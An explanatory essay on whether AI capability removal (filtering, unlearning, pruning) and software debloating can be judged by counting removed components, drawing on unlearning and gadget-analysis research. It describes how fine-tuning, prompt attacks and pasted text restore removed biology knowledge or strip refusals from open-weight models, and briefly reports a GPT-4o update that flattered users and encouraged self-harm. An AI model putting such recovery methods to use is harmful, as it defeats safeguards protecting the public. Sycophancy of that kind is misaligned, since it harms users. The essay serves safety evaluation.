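# Can Capability Removal in AI Models Be Measured by Counting What Was Removed?

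## What it means to measure removal by counting

Capability removal is a family of methods for making an AI model safer by taking out a dangerous ability, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious. Researchers often report the result as the percentage of harmful documents, facts or correct test answers that are gone. Software security has a similar figure, the fall in the number of gadgets, which are short pieces of existing code that an attacker can chain together. For both figures, the question is whether removing 90% of the dangerous components makes the system 90% safer.

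The percentage describes the components that were removed, while safety depends on what someone can still do with the system. Inferring safety from the percentage therefore requires an argument with several premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

### Language models and open weights

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces text. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are set by numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand, so there is no index of where each piece ended up. Developers can later fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller body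 of data, to adapt it to a task or change how it responds.

Developers often fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them usually stays in the weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can partly manage this risk by filtering inputs and outputs, watching for misuse and closing accounts. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, points out that users of such a model can delete the filtering code or fine-tune the refusals away, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers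 found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken its guardrails.

Removal is appealing because an attacker gains much less by stripping off a model's refusals if the weights never held the dangerous knowledge, or no longer hold it. The developer Thinking Machines gives a similar reason in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Because release is irreversible, the company studies beforehand whether it can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

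### Filtering, unlearning and pruning

In data filtering, the developer removes unwanted material from the training data before training the model, so the model never learns it directly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters this way in *Deep Ignorance*. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of keywords on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and dangerous applications.

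Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer supplies a forget set, the examples the model should lose, and a retain set, the examples it should keep. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning typically means retraining from scratch without the forget set, which usually takes too much computation for large models. Approximate unlearning alters the existing weights to get a similar result with less computation.

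Pruning deletes selected weights or units, for instance by setting them to zero. It can be used for approximate unlearning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes a targeted version, in which researchers look for the parameters that encode the unwanted knowledge and delete them. But deleting parts of a network does not always make it safer. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) includes a general-purpose pruning method among the attacks it uses to try to recover removed knowledge.

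### The removal ratio

To produce a removal count, somebody draws up an inventory of components, marks those that the method took out, and divides:

removal ratio = components removed ÷ components in the inventory

The inventory may hold gadgets, documents, facts, test questions or weights, and the ratio is easy to misread because it looks the same in each case. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the documents used in the main phase of training and 9.36% of those used in a shorter final phase. These are percentages of the whole collection, including harmless web pages, so they do not measure the share of dangerous material that the filter caught. That share may well have been far higher, because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much in order to miss little.

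Che and colleagues built a ratio out of test results instead. They took a model with 8 billion parameters, applied eight unlearning methods to its knowledge of dual-use biology, and tested it on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which blind guessing gets 25% right. Their unlearning score takes the drop in accuracy on this test, subtracts any drop in general ability, and divides by the distance between the original accuracy and guessing. The original model answered 70% correctly. After representation rerouting, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, it answered 26% correctly, while a weighted average of its results on three general tests fell by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then

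(0.70 − 0.26 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.96

A score of 1 would mean that the model was purely guessing on the biology questions and performed as well as before on everything else. This is about as carefully designed as a removal ratio gets, because it has a sensible zero, a sensible maximum and a penalty for side effects. However, it still covers only one list of questions, asked in one way.

### Count, joint ability and cost

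Three quantities are easy to confuse: how many components were removed, what the remaining components can do together, and how many resources an adversary needs to make them do it.

A count of removed components can be a poor measure of what the remaining components can do together. Suppose a method removes each dangerous component with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A harmful task that needs three particular components together remains possible with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A task that needs any one of ten interchangeable components remains possible unless all ten are removed, so its probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The removal ratio is around 90% in both cases, which understates the gain in safety for the first task and badly overstates it for the second. An evaluator cannot tell from the ratio which kind of task an attacker has in mind.

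Barez and colleagues distinguish between knowledge and capabilities in language models. They regard knowledge, such as a specific fact, as fairly localised, while capabilities arise when many pieces of knowledge interact, sometimes across different fields. On this view, counting the facts removed measures at best the loss of knowledge that a capability draws on, not the loss of the capability itself.

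The effort needed to restore a capability matters because removal is seldom permanent. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work sufficiently burdensome. That burden can be measured in training steps (each step is one update of the weights), hours, money, data or skill. These measures do not convert neatly into each other either. A model that withstands thousands of steps may still give way to a run that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of training examples or more, but when other teams test such defences, the best of those applied after the main training last only several hundred steps. It is unclear whether collecting suitable training data would be a serious obstacle.

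### Three levels of access

What the remaining components can do, and at what cost, also depends on what the adversary may touch.

At the lowest level, the adversary can only ask questions, through a chat window or a programming interface. They can word the questions as deviously as they like, but any dangerous knowledge in the answer must come from the weights. Evaluators can test this level without inspecting the model's internals, but they can never test it exhaustively because, as Che and colleagues note, there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. The worst answer testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst answer the model can give.

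An adversary who can supply text can give the model the missing knowledge, for example by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt or adding a search tool that fetches scientific papers. The model then needs only the general ability to read and apply that text. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in this way. *UnUnlearning* (2024) extends the point to exact unlearning, arguing that even a model that has perfectly lost some knowledge can behave as if it had it once the text is in the prompt. Supplying text differs from merely asking a question in that the dangerous content comes from the adversary rather than the model, though the line is blurry because a long question also carries information.

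The highest level of access is the ability to change the weights, by fine-tuning, pruning or other edits. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, and so would anyone who stole the weights of a closed one. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, which gives customers a limited form of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example.

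The model that scored 0.96 after representation rerouting shows how much the level can matter. Without an attack, it answered 26% of the biology questions correctly. The best of five prompt attacks raised this to 28%, and the best of six attacks that altered the weights or the model's internal activity raised it to 66%, close to the original 70%. Some of that rise could in principle be new learning, since the fine-tuning attacks trained the model on biology papers or general text. But whether the knowledge was recovered or newly learned makes little practical difference to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights.

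### From a count to a claim about safety

The inference from "90% of the components are gone" to "the system is about 90% safer" needs at least these four premises:

1. The inventory is complete.
2. The components matter about equally.
3. The remaining components cannot substitute for the removed ones.
4. Nothing can be put back.

A complete inventory is hard to make for a trained model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that often share a name. One, which it calls untraining, is to undo the effect of the listed examples. The other is to remove the whole concept that the examples represent. The goals coincide if the list contains every training example of the concept, but in practice nobody can write such a list. In the paper's example, which uses a dataset of shapes, the forget set holds one star and two circles.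 A model retrained without them fails on the star, because few other stars remain in the data, but it still gets the two circles right, because it has learned about circles from the others. The removal ratio is 100%, yet the model can still recognise circles. A very general ability, such as detecting edges in images, may draw on so many different examples that no natural subset of the data corresponds to it. In that case, it is unclear what a complete inventory would contain.

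Dividing the number of items removed by the total counts every item as equally important. In a multiple-choice test, each question adds the same amount to the score, whether it covers background knowledge or the one step on which the rest depends. Software security researchers encountered this problem early. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, argue that the total number of gadgets is irrelevant to an attacker, who needs particular ones, and that a lower count means better security only if the removed gadgets were critical and no equivalents remain.

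Their second condition is the premise about substitutes. In a language model, a substitute need not resemble what it replaces. A removed fact may follow logically from facts the developer kept. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may also rebuild an unlearned capability by recombining harmless knowledge, for example by working out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They therefore consider it inadequate to check only whether a model can reproduce the examples it was supposed to forget.

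Whether removed knowledge can be restored depends on a person's level of access to the model. Someone who can only ask questions cannot restore it. Someone who can supply text restores it for the length of a conversation, and someone who can change the weights may restore it permanently. The evidence on how hard it is to restore knowledge by changing the weights is mixed, even for a single removal method, filtering the training data. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times what the post-training defences in the same comparison withstood. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in October 2026, describes filtering in open-weight protein models as effective and selective, but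 not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Durability measured on a language model may therefore be a poor guide to other kinds of model.

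## Why the number of gadgets removed from a program says little about attacks

The number of gadgets removed from a program is a poor guide to how much harder an attack has become, even though gadgets are easy to count. A compiled program is a fixed sequence of bytes, and a scanner can usually list its gadgets in less than a minute. No comparable list exists of the dangerous knowledge in a language model's weights, so it is easier to test in ordinary software whether a removal count supports a claim about safety.

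### How attackers came to reuse existing code

To take over a running program, an attacker must divert it from its normal course, often through a bug in the way it handles memory, and then make it do what the attacker wants. Attackers once did the second part by injecting code, which meant placing their own instructions in the program's memory as if they were ordinary data and then directing the processor to them. To prevent this, operating systems began to enforce a rule that a region of memory can be writable or executable, but not both. By 2007, a patch for Linux and recent versions of OpenBSD and Microsoft Windows enforced this rule. Attackers could still write bytes into memory, but the processor would not run them.

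Attackers then turned to instructions that the program already contained. At first they called whole functions from the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. Defenders thought this attack was weaker than injecting code, because the attacker could only call one function after another, without the branching of a normal program, and could only use functions that were present. The library's maintainers might therefore limit attacks by removing the functions most useful to attackers. A similar hope later motivated debloating.

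*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that neither limit holds. Its attack uses fragments of two or three instructions each instead of whole functions, and together these fragments can carry out any computation. Deleting functions does not stop the attack, because it calls none. Shacham conjectured that any sufficiently large body of code for x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, contains enough fragments for such an attack.

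Researchers now usually call each such fragment a gadget, though Shacham used the word for a small group of fragments that together perform one task. A gadget ends in a return, an indirect jump or an indirect call. These instructions send the processor to an address held in memory or in a register (a small storage slot inside the processor), so an attacker who controls that address decides which gadget runs next.

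Brown and Pande divide gadgets by what they do. Functional gadgets do the computing, such as adding two numbers or loading a value into a register. Special-purpose gadgets do other work that an attack may depend on. Some make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, for instance to start another program. Others keep the chain of gadgets running when it does not rely on return instructions. Special-purpose gadgets are usually much rarer than functional ones, and some attacks are impossible without a particular type.

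### Why debloating papers count gadgets

A program with less code usually has fewer gadgets, so a debloating tool that removes unused features can be expected to lower the total. Anyone can measure the effect by running a free scanner such as ROPgadget before and after debloating and subtracting the second count from the first. The measure also relates to a type of attack that security researchers take very seriously. Brown and Pande acknowledge all these advantages before criticising the measure.

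Researchers have used gadget counts to evaluate three well-known tools. One of them, CHISEL, repeatedly deletes parts of a program's source code and keeps a deletion if the program still passes a set of tests. In *Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran CHISEL on ten Unix utilities and cut the total number of gadgets by 66%, from 6,752 to 2,285. They called this a reduction in the potential attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker could exploit.

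TRIMMER takes the settings that a user always runs a program with and removes the code that those settings make unreachable. Sharif, Abubakar and colleagues (2018) reported in *TRIMMER* that the tool removed an average of 20% of gadgets across 13 applications, and at most 87%. Besides the total, they counted system-call gadgets separately and found that no gadget stayed at its original location, so an attack written for the original program would probably fail on the new one.

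Counting gadgets rests on the premise, stated in *RAZOR* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2019), that the number of reusable gadgets indicates how vulnerable a program is once an attacker can divert it. The paper also uses this number to compare tools. RAZOR, which works on compiled programs and does not need the source code, removed 61.9% of gadgets, while CHISEL removed 85.1%.

Qian and colleagues' own paper gives a reason to distrust that ranking. They checked the same programs for known security bugs and found that CHISEL eliminated two more than RAZOR, but also brought back three old ones by deleting the patches that had fixed them. RAZOR brought back none. CHISEL's versions of seven of the ten programs also failed tests of functions they were supposed to keep. Deleting a safety check can remove gadgets just as deleting an unused feature can, so a tool that cuts too much may get a better score.

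Debloating tools commonly remove too much. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) worked out by hand which lines of 11 programs were needed for a chosen function, and compared those lines with the output of eight tools. Tools that decide what to keep by running test cases removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. They often deleted error handling, which test cases rarely trigger. In multithreaded programs, they also deleted instructions that stop threads from interfering with each other.

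The percentage also varies between teams testing the same debloating tool, so it does not depend on the tool alone. On the same ten programs, Heo and colleagues reported a 66% reduction and Qian and colleagues reported 85.1%. For the search utility grep, Heo and colleagues reported a 61% reduction and Brown and Pande reported only 36%, although both started from roughly 1,050 gadgets. Different compiler settings or slightly different debloated source code may explain the gap.

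Researchers still use gadget counts. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) measures attack surface reduction by counting gadgets with ROPgadget, as earlier studies did, though it also counts the vulnerabilities that debloating removes and introduces. Bilal and colleagues describe widespread scepticism about such proxies and warn that they often create a false sense of accomplishment. The field has not agreed on a replacement. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023), Brown, Meily and colleagues surveyed more than 70 articles and found 30 different metrics. When they tested ten tools on 20 programs, the tools typically did not improve security significantly.

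### What an attacker needs from the remaining gadgets

Shacham's earlier work supports Brown and Pande's point that an attacker needs particular gadgets rather than many. A scan of one version of the C library found thousands of usable fragments, but the attack needed only a small subset of them. The scanner did not record how often each fragment occurred, because one copy is enough for an attacker. According to Brown and Pande, later research on attack techniques and on tools that assemble gadgets automatically confirmed that attackers do not need a large or diverse collection.

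The count is also misleading when several gadgets do the same thing. If a program contains 40 gadgets that can load a value into a certain register, an attacker can still load it after 39 are deleted and loses that ability only when the last one is deleted.

But substitutes are not always equally good. Shacham noted that other fragments could have replaced the chosen ones, "perhaps less conveniently". For example, a substitute might overwrite a value that the attacker needs later, and the attacker would have to work around this. Removing the convenient gadgets can therefore make an attack more laborious without making it impossible. The count does not measure this benefit because it gives convenient and inconvenient gadgets the same weight.

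Brown and Pande's most surprising finding is that removing code also creates new gadgets, so debloating may add to an attacker's options. If the debloated program contained only gadgets from the original, an attacker could not do anything with them that was impossible before, and debloating would at worst achieve little.

### How removing code creates gadgets

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the instructions that the processor runs, and it rearranges those instructions to make the program faster. When a debloating tool deletes some source code, the compiler may therefore translate the surrounding code differently, even though the tool didn't edit that code.

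Brown and Pande illustrate this with curl_version, a function in libcurl, a library for transferring data over networks. They removed eight lines of the function's source code. The original function ended with three blocks of instructions connected by jumps. Without the eight lines, the compiler merged the blocks into one. It could then reorder instructions across the former block boundaries, and different instructions ended up just before the final return.

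The function's original ending contained three intended gadgets, meaning gadgets made of instructions that the compiler deliberately put there. One disappeared and two new ones appeared, so the number of intended gadgets at the function's end rose from three to four, even though the function became shorter.

Other compiler operations can have similar effects. If debloating removes some of the places that call a function, the compiler may copy the function's body into the remaining ones. If debloating leaves a variable with only one possible value, the compiler may replace the variable with that value and simplify the code that depends on it. These changes can put new instructions in front of a return, jump or call.

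New gadgets also arise from unintended instructions. On x86 processors, instructions vary in length and no marker separates them, so a processor that starts in the middle of one will often execute a valid but different instruction. Shacham compares this to English written without spaces or punctuation. A reader who starts in the wrong place can find "dress" in "address" or "head" in "theaddress". An attacker can choose the starting point, so unintended gadgets are as available as intended ones. They do not occur on processors such as MIPS, where all instructions have the same length and start at fixed intervals.

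In curl_version, the last block of the original function begins with a four-byte instruction that adjusts the stack, an area of memory that holds return addresses and other data. If the processor starts three bytes late, it reads the last byte of this instruction and the next two bytes as a subtraction that changes a value in memory. The debloated version of the block contains two references to memory locations that the original block did not have. If the processor starts in the middle of these, it reads a bitwise OR and several additions, still followed by the return instruction. Deleting eight lines of source code replaced one set of accidental operations with another, a change that a programmer could hardly have predicted from the source.

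### How many of the remaining gadgets are new

Brown and Pande measured the effect by debloating programs with two tools. They ran CHISEL on nine of the Unix utilities from its own benchmark. They ran their own tool, CARVE, on four packages. CARVE relies on developers to mark the lines of source code that belong to each feature. They used it at three levels, from conservative, which removes some peripheral features, to aggressive, which keeps only a small core. This gave 21 debloating scenarios across 13 packages. In each, they counted a gadget as new if the original program did not contain it.

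The total number of gadgets fell in all 21 scenarios, by between 2% and 84%. Yet new gadgets made up between 33% and 72% of the functional gadgets that remained, and in 10 scenarios they were the majority. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives a minimum of 35% and 12 scenarios with a majority.) The following scenarios show how loosely the two percentages are related:

| Program | Tool and level | Fall in total gadgets | New functional gadgets | New gadgets as a share of remaining functional gadgets |
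|---|---|---|---|---|
| tar | CHISEL | 1,355 (84%) | 144 | 57% |
| rm | CHISEL | 384 (72%) | 77 | 52% |
| grep | CHISEL | 378 (36%) | 479 | 72% |
| libcurl | CARVE, aggressive | 3,766 (40%) | 3,334 | 58% |
| libcurl | CARVE, conservative | 214 (2%) | 4,727 | 51% |
| Mongoose | CARVE, conservative | 18 (2%) | 412 | 33% |

The fall in the total is a net figure:

fall in total = old gadgets lost − new gadgets created

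In grep, the total number of gadgets fell by 378 although 479 new functional ones appeared, so more than 850 of the old ones must have disappeared. In the conservative version of libcurl, roughly 5,000 gadgets disappeared and nearly as many new ones appeared, so the total fell by only 2%.

The archiving program tar had the best result by the usual measure, with 84% fewer gadgets after debloating. The debloated version had about 250 functional gadgets, but 144 of them were new, so only about 110 of the original 1,600 or so survived. An attack prepared for the original program would probably not work on this version. But an attacker who obtains a copy of the debloated program can scan it and try to build a new attack from its 250 gadgets. The 84% figure does not show whether those gadgets are enough for an attack.

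New special-purpose gadgets appeared in 14 of the 21 scenarios, mostly in small numbers, but even a few of these gadgets can matter a great deal. The conservative version of libcurl contained five system-call gadgets, all new. The earlier results of Sharif and colleagues include similar cases. In memcached, a program that stores data temporarily for fast access, TRIMMER lowered the total from 883 gadgets to 641 but raised the number of system-call gadgets from zero to one, so an attacker who needs one may well prefer the reduced version.

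Such cases were not typical of TRIMMER. It removed all 11 system-call gadgets from curl, the command-line program built on libcurl, and cut the total number of gadgets by about 87%. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that debloating can introduce gadgets, but observed that it mostly reduces their number. That was true of the totals, and often of system-call gadgets too. But a reader who sees only the total cannot tell a program like curl from one like memcached.

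The share of new gadgets is also a count, and a new gadget may be useless to an attacker or differ only trivially from one that disappeared. Brown and Pande's figures therefore do not mean that debloating made all 21 programs more dangerous. To find out, they had to examine what the gadgets could do, for example by measuring expressivity, the number of kinds of basic operation that a set of gadgets can perform. The figures also exclude shared libraries that a program loads when it starts, although an attacker may be able to use gadgets from those too. They do show that the remaining gadgets are not a subset of the original ones, so a lower total does not guarantee that the attacker has gained nothing.

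A removal count supports a claim about safety only if, among other things, nothing can be put back. That condition fails in these programs even before an attacker acts, because removing code introduces new gadgets.

### Changing the gadgets without removing any features

If gadgets depend so heavily on how the compiler arranges instructions, they should change even without debloating. In *Not So Fast*, Brown, Pruett and colleagues (2020) tested this by building 1,187 versions of 20 programs with GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers. The versions of each program had the same features and differed only in the compiler and its optimisation settings, which control how it rearranges code to make a program faster or smaller. For the main comparison, the researchers built each program without optimisation and at three standard optimisation levels. They discarded duplicate and unusable gadgets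 before comparing the rest.

In every version built at any of the three optimisation levels, more than two-thirds of the useful gadgets were absent from the unoptimised version. Excluding the two smallest programs, the share was at least 84%. In the earlier study's four conservative debloating scenarios, new gadgets averaged 39.5%. Both optimisation and debloating therefore introduce new gadgets. This seems to be a normal result of changing and recompiling a program, and turning on optimisation changes far more of the program than removing a few features does.

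Changing the compiler's optimisation level raised the total number of gadgets in some cases and lowered it in others. The version-control program git contained 19,472 gadgets when GCC compiled it without optimisation and 12,696 at the first optimisation level, a fall of 35%. With Clang, the same change raised the total by 45%, from 13,198 to 19,177, but the total fell to 12,266 at the second level. A change of compiler settings can therefore reduce the total by more than TRIMMER's average of 20% without removing any features. Debloating researchers can avoid this error by using the same settings before and after, but they cannot prevent the removal of code from changing how the compiler handles the code that remains, as it did in curl_version.

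The changes in the total were also a poor guide to what the gadgets could do. After the 35% fall in git, the remaining gadgets could still perform every type of operation on the study's three checklists. In the compression program gzip, Clang's second optimisation level lowered the total from 350 to 343, but the number of operations covered on one checklist rose from 11 to 23 out of 35. Among the optimised versions of programs whose gadgets did not already cover everything on the checklists, 87% covered more operations on at least one checklist than the unoptimised version did.

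Brown and colleagues traced the new gadgets to several causes. Some optimisations duplicate the instructions in which gadgets end. For example, the compiler may replace a return shared by several paths through a function with a separate return for each path, and each copy adds gadgets. Other optimisations create gadgets by moving code. A jump instruction contains the distance to its target, which can change when code moves. In libcurl, one such change produced a distance containing a byte with the same value as the return instruction. An attacker could use that byte as the end of several unintended gadgets, although the jump still worked as before. Clang also has an optimisation that replaces certain function calls with jumps, which removes some types of special-purpose gadget but can create another type.

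Brown and colleagues targeted these causes with five procedures that rework a finished program, for instance by merging duplicated returns and changing the layout so that distances no longer contain harmful bytes. The procedures removed an average of 31.8% of the useful gadgets and reduced expressivity in 78% of cases, with almost no effect on speed. In most of these programs the attacker lost abilities as well as gadgets, whereas the attacker had lost none of the operations on the checklists when git's total fell by slightly more.

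## Measuring what the remaining gadgets can do

How well a debloated program resists code-reuse attacks depends on what an attacker can do with the remaining gadgets and how much effort that takes. In 2019, Brown and Pande proposed replacing the gadget count with two measures, expressivity and the availability of special-purpose gadgets. They added gadget quality and gadget locality in an expanded version of the paper in 2020. Their software, the Gadget Set Analyzer, usually takes less than 30 seconds to analyse a program and three debloated versions of it, so the new measures are almost as easy to obtain as the old count.

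### Four measures of a gadget set

To measure expressivity, the analyser sorts gadgets into classes of operation, such as adding two numbers, loading a value into a register or branching on a condition. It then counts the classes that contain at least one gadget. Deleting a gadget therefore lowers the count only if no other gadget remains in its class.

Brown and Pande compare the covered classes with three checklists that Homescu and colleagues proposed in 2012. The first lists 11 classes that an attacker needs for a practical attack using gadgets that end in returns. The second lists 35 classes for a practical attack that also works against address space layout randomisation, a defence that loads code at unpredictable addresses. The third lists 17 classes that are enough for any computation. Attackers often don't need gadgets that can perform any computation, because they may use gadgets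 only to get around the memory protection and do the rest with injected code.

The analyser counts each type of special-purpose gadget separately. The most important changes are a fall to zero, which can rule out a whole kind of attack, and a rise from zero, which can make one possible.

Gadget quality measures how awkward a gadget is to use. An attacker wants a gadget that does only one job, but many also overwrite a register, move the stack or take a conditional branch. The analyser first discards gadgets whose side effects make them unusable. Each remaining gadget starts at 0 and gains between 0.5 and 4 points for each side effect. A conditional branch, for example, adds 2. Despite the name, a higher quality score means a gadget is harder to use, so defenders want the average score to rise. Brown and Pande adapted this method from earlier work by Follner and colleagues.

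Gadget locality is the percentage of the remaining gadgets that are unaltered and at the same address as in the original program. A finished attack contains a list of gadget addresses, so it will very probably fail if the gadgets have moved. An attacker cannot reuse an attack written for the original program if locality is 0%, but at 100% the old attack still works unless it relies on a gadget that debloating removed.

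Expressivity and availability describe what the gadgets can do together. Quality and locality say more about the attacker's costs.

### When fewer gadgets can do more

Brown and Pande applied these measures to the same 21 debloating scenarios. The total number of gadgets had fallen in all of them. In 15, coverage also fell on at least one checklist and rose on none, so the count and coverage at least fell together. Coverage did not change in two scenarios. In the remaining four, it rose on at least one checklist, so debloating gave the attacker an operation that the scanner had not found in the original program.

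The table shows coverage before and after debloating in six of the scenarios, including three of the four in which it rose.

| Program | Tool and level | Fall in total gadgets | Classes covered, of 11 | Of 35 | Of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libcurl | CARVE, aggressive | 40% | 9 → 10 | 25 → 24 | 10 → 10 |
| libcurl | CARVE, conservative | 2% | 9 → 9 | 25 → 26 | 10 → 11 |
| Bftpd | CARVE, moderate | 16% | 6 → 7 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 6 |
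| Mongoose | CARVE, conservative | 2% | 7 → 7 | 16 → 10 | 8 → 8 |
| grep | CHISEL | 36% | 5 → 3 | 11 → 6 | 7 → 2 |
| tar | CHISEL | 84% | 5 → 3 | 9 → 5 | 5 → 1 |

Aggressive debloating cut libcurl's gadget count by 40%, a net fall of 3,766. Yet coverage rose from 9 to 10 of the 11 classes for a practical attack, and fell by only one on the list of 35 classes. In the web server Mongoose, conservative debloating lowered the total by just 18 gadgets, but it eliminated six of the 16 classes the program had covered on the same list, a larger loss for the attacker than in libcurl.

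In three of the four cases where coverage rose on some checklists, it fell on another. Only the conservative version of libcurl gained on some checklists without losing on any. No version of any program, original or debloated, covered a whole checklist. It is unclear how much an attacker gains from one more class if the attack also needs a class that is still missing, though an attack that needs fewer classes may already be possible.

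CHISEL reduced expressivity most consistently, in small Unix utilities from which it removed a great deal of code. Brown and Pande found weaker results for larger programs and more cautious debloating. A gadget count may therefore be a better guide for a small utility that has lost most of its code than for a large library that has lost a few features.

The results for special-purpose gadgets were also mixed. Debloating eliminated at least one type in eight scenarios, including all the system-call gadgets in six of CHISEL's nine utilities. In four scenarios, the number of gadgets of some type rose, and Mongoose gained a new type. The moderately debloated version of libcurl lost all four of the original's system-call gadgets. The aggressively debloated version had fewer features but contained four new system-call gadgets, so it would be more useful to an attacker who needed a system call.

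Debloating usually reduced the number of usable gadgets, but it often made the average one easier to use, which means a lower score. In 11 scenarios, Brown and Pande found a significant fall in the average score for at least one kind of gadget and no significant rise for any other. They found the opposite in only two. They treat a fall in the average as bad for security, but this is debatable. If a program has three gadgets with scores of 0, 0 and 3, deleting the hardest one to use lowers the average from 1 to 0, even though the attacker has only lost an option.

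Something similar may have happened in tar. The number of usable gadgets ending in returns fell from 421 to 123, and their average score fell from 1.59 to 1.15. The lower average could mean that debloating introduced convenient gadgets or that it removed many inconvenient ones. An attacker chooses the best available gadget for each step, so the scores of the best gadgets in each class would be more informative than the overall average.

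The clearest result was for locality, which was 0% in 19 of the 21 scenarios. In the other two, only three and five gadgets stayed the same. Even light debloating therefore defeats an attack written for the original, at least until the attacker scans the new version. This protects users most when they remove different features, because an attacker then has to prepare a separate attack for each version. If everyone installs the same debloated version, the attacker needs only one new attack. Recompiling the program probably accounts for some of the benefit.

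### Using the measures to choose what to remove

The conservative version of libcurl was the worst case for expressivity, and it also had one more system-call gadget than the original. Brown and Pande tried to fix it by removing less code. The analyser could not identify the functions that contained the new gadgets, so Brown and Pande compared the features removed from the three versions of libcurl and guessed that two groups of features were responsible. They put back the code for SCP, a protocol for copying files, and RTSP, a protocol for controlling media streams.

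The new version covered fewer of the 35 classes than the original and the same number of the 17. It also had fewer system-call gadgets. It had one new special-purpose gadget, but Brown and Pande examined it by hand and found that it did exactly the same thing as one in the original. Keeping two features that the user did not need therefore left the attacker with fewer abilities than removing them had. A developer who looked only at the gadget count would have had no reason to try keeping them.

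However, the gadget measures cover only what happens after an attacker has diverted the program. The code for the two protocols may also have bugs that make the program easier to divert, and a developer would have to weigh that risk separately.

### Two tools on the same program

Brown and Pande also compared CHISEL with their own tool, CARVE, on chown, a Unix utility that changes the owner of a file. Both tools had to remove the same options, which control how chown works through folders and what it reports to the user.

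| Measure | Original | CHISEL | CARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gadgets | 502 | 175 | 373 |
| Classes covered, of 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Classes covered, of 35 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Classes covered, of 17 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Usable gadgets ending in a return (average score) | 223 (1.33) | 99 (1.34) | 132 (0.92) |
| Usable gadgets ending in a jump or call (average score) | 61 (0.67) | 12 (0.29) | 7 (1.85) |
| Usable gadgets ending in a call (average score) | 32 (0.63) | 7 (0.36) | 6 (2.12) |
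| Types of special-purpose gadget, of 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Locality | – | 0% | 0% |

CHISEL removed 65.1% of the gadgets and CARVE 25.7%. CHISEL also did better on expressivity. It left coverage at 3 of 11 classes on one list and lowered it on the other two, while CARVE raised it from 3 to 5 of 11 and from 9 to 13 of 35. Here the gadget count ranks the tools in the same order as expressivity. Its main failing is that it makes CARVE's result look like a modest improvement, although CARVE's version covers more classes than the original program.

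CARVE did better on gadgets that end in jumps or calls. It left fewer usable ones, and they were much harder to use. CHISEL's remaining gadgets of this kind were on average easier to use than those in the original. The two tools did equally well on the other measures. Both eliminated all four system-call gadgets, and neither left a gadget unchanged at its old address.

Brown and Pande conclude that CHISEL clearly outperformed CARVE in only one respect. This seems a little generous to CARVE, their own tool, because CHISEL also left fewer usable gadgets ending in returns, and those were harder to use than the ones CARVE left. CARVE's advantage comes from a handful of gadgets, and the two table rows that show it overlap, because the row for jumps and calls also includes gadgets ending in a call. A defender who expects an attack based on returns would choose CHISEL, but one who has already blocked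 such attacks by other means might choose CARVE.

### What the new measures leave out

Expressivity is still a count, but of classes instead of gadgets. This solves the problem of duplicates, but each class adds one to the total whether or not an attacker needs it. If an attack needs three particular classes, a program that covers only those three is vulnerable to it, while a program that covers 10 of the 11 classes is not if it lacks one of the three.

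The scanner also looks only at short gadgets that end in returns, so it reports too little expressivity when a longer gadget performs an operation that no short one does. Debloating may therefore seem to add a class that was already available through a longer gadget, or to remove one that still is. For attacks based on jumps and calls, Brown and Pande could measure the number and quality of gadgets but not their expressivity.

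The analyser also ignores shared libraries. CHISEL's version of chown covers only 3 of 11 classes by itself, but an attacker who can find the standard C library in memory may have many more. Address randomisation makes the library harder to find, but debloating the program alone does not affect the library.

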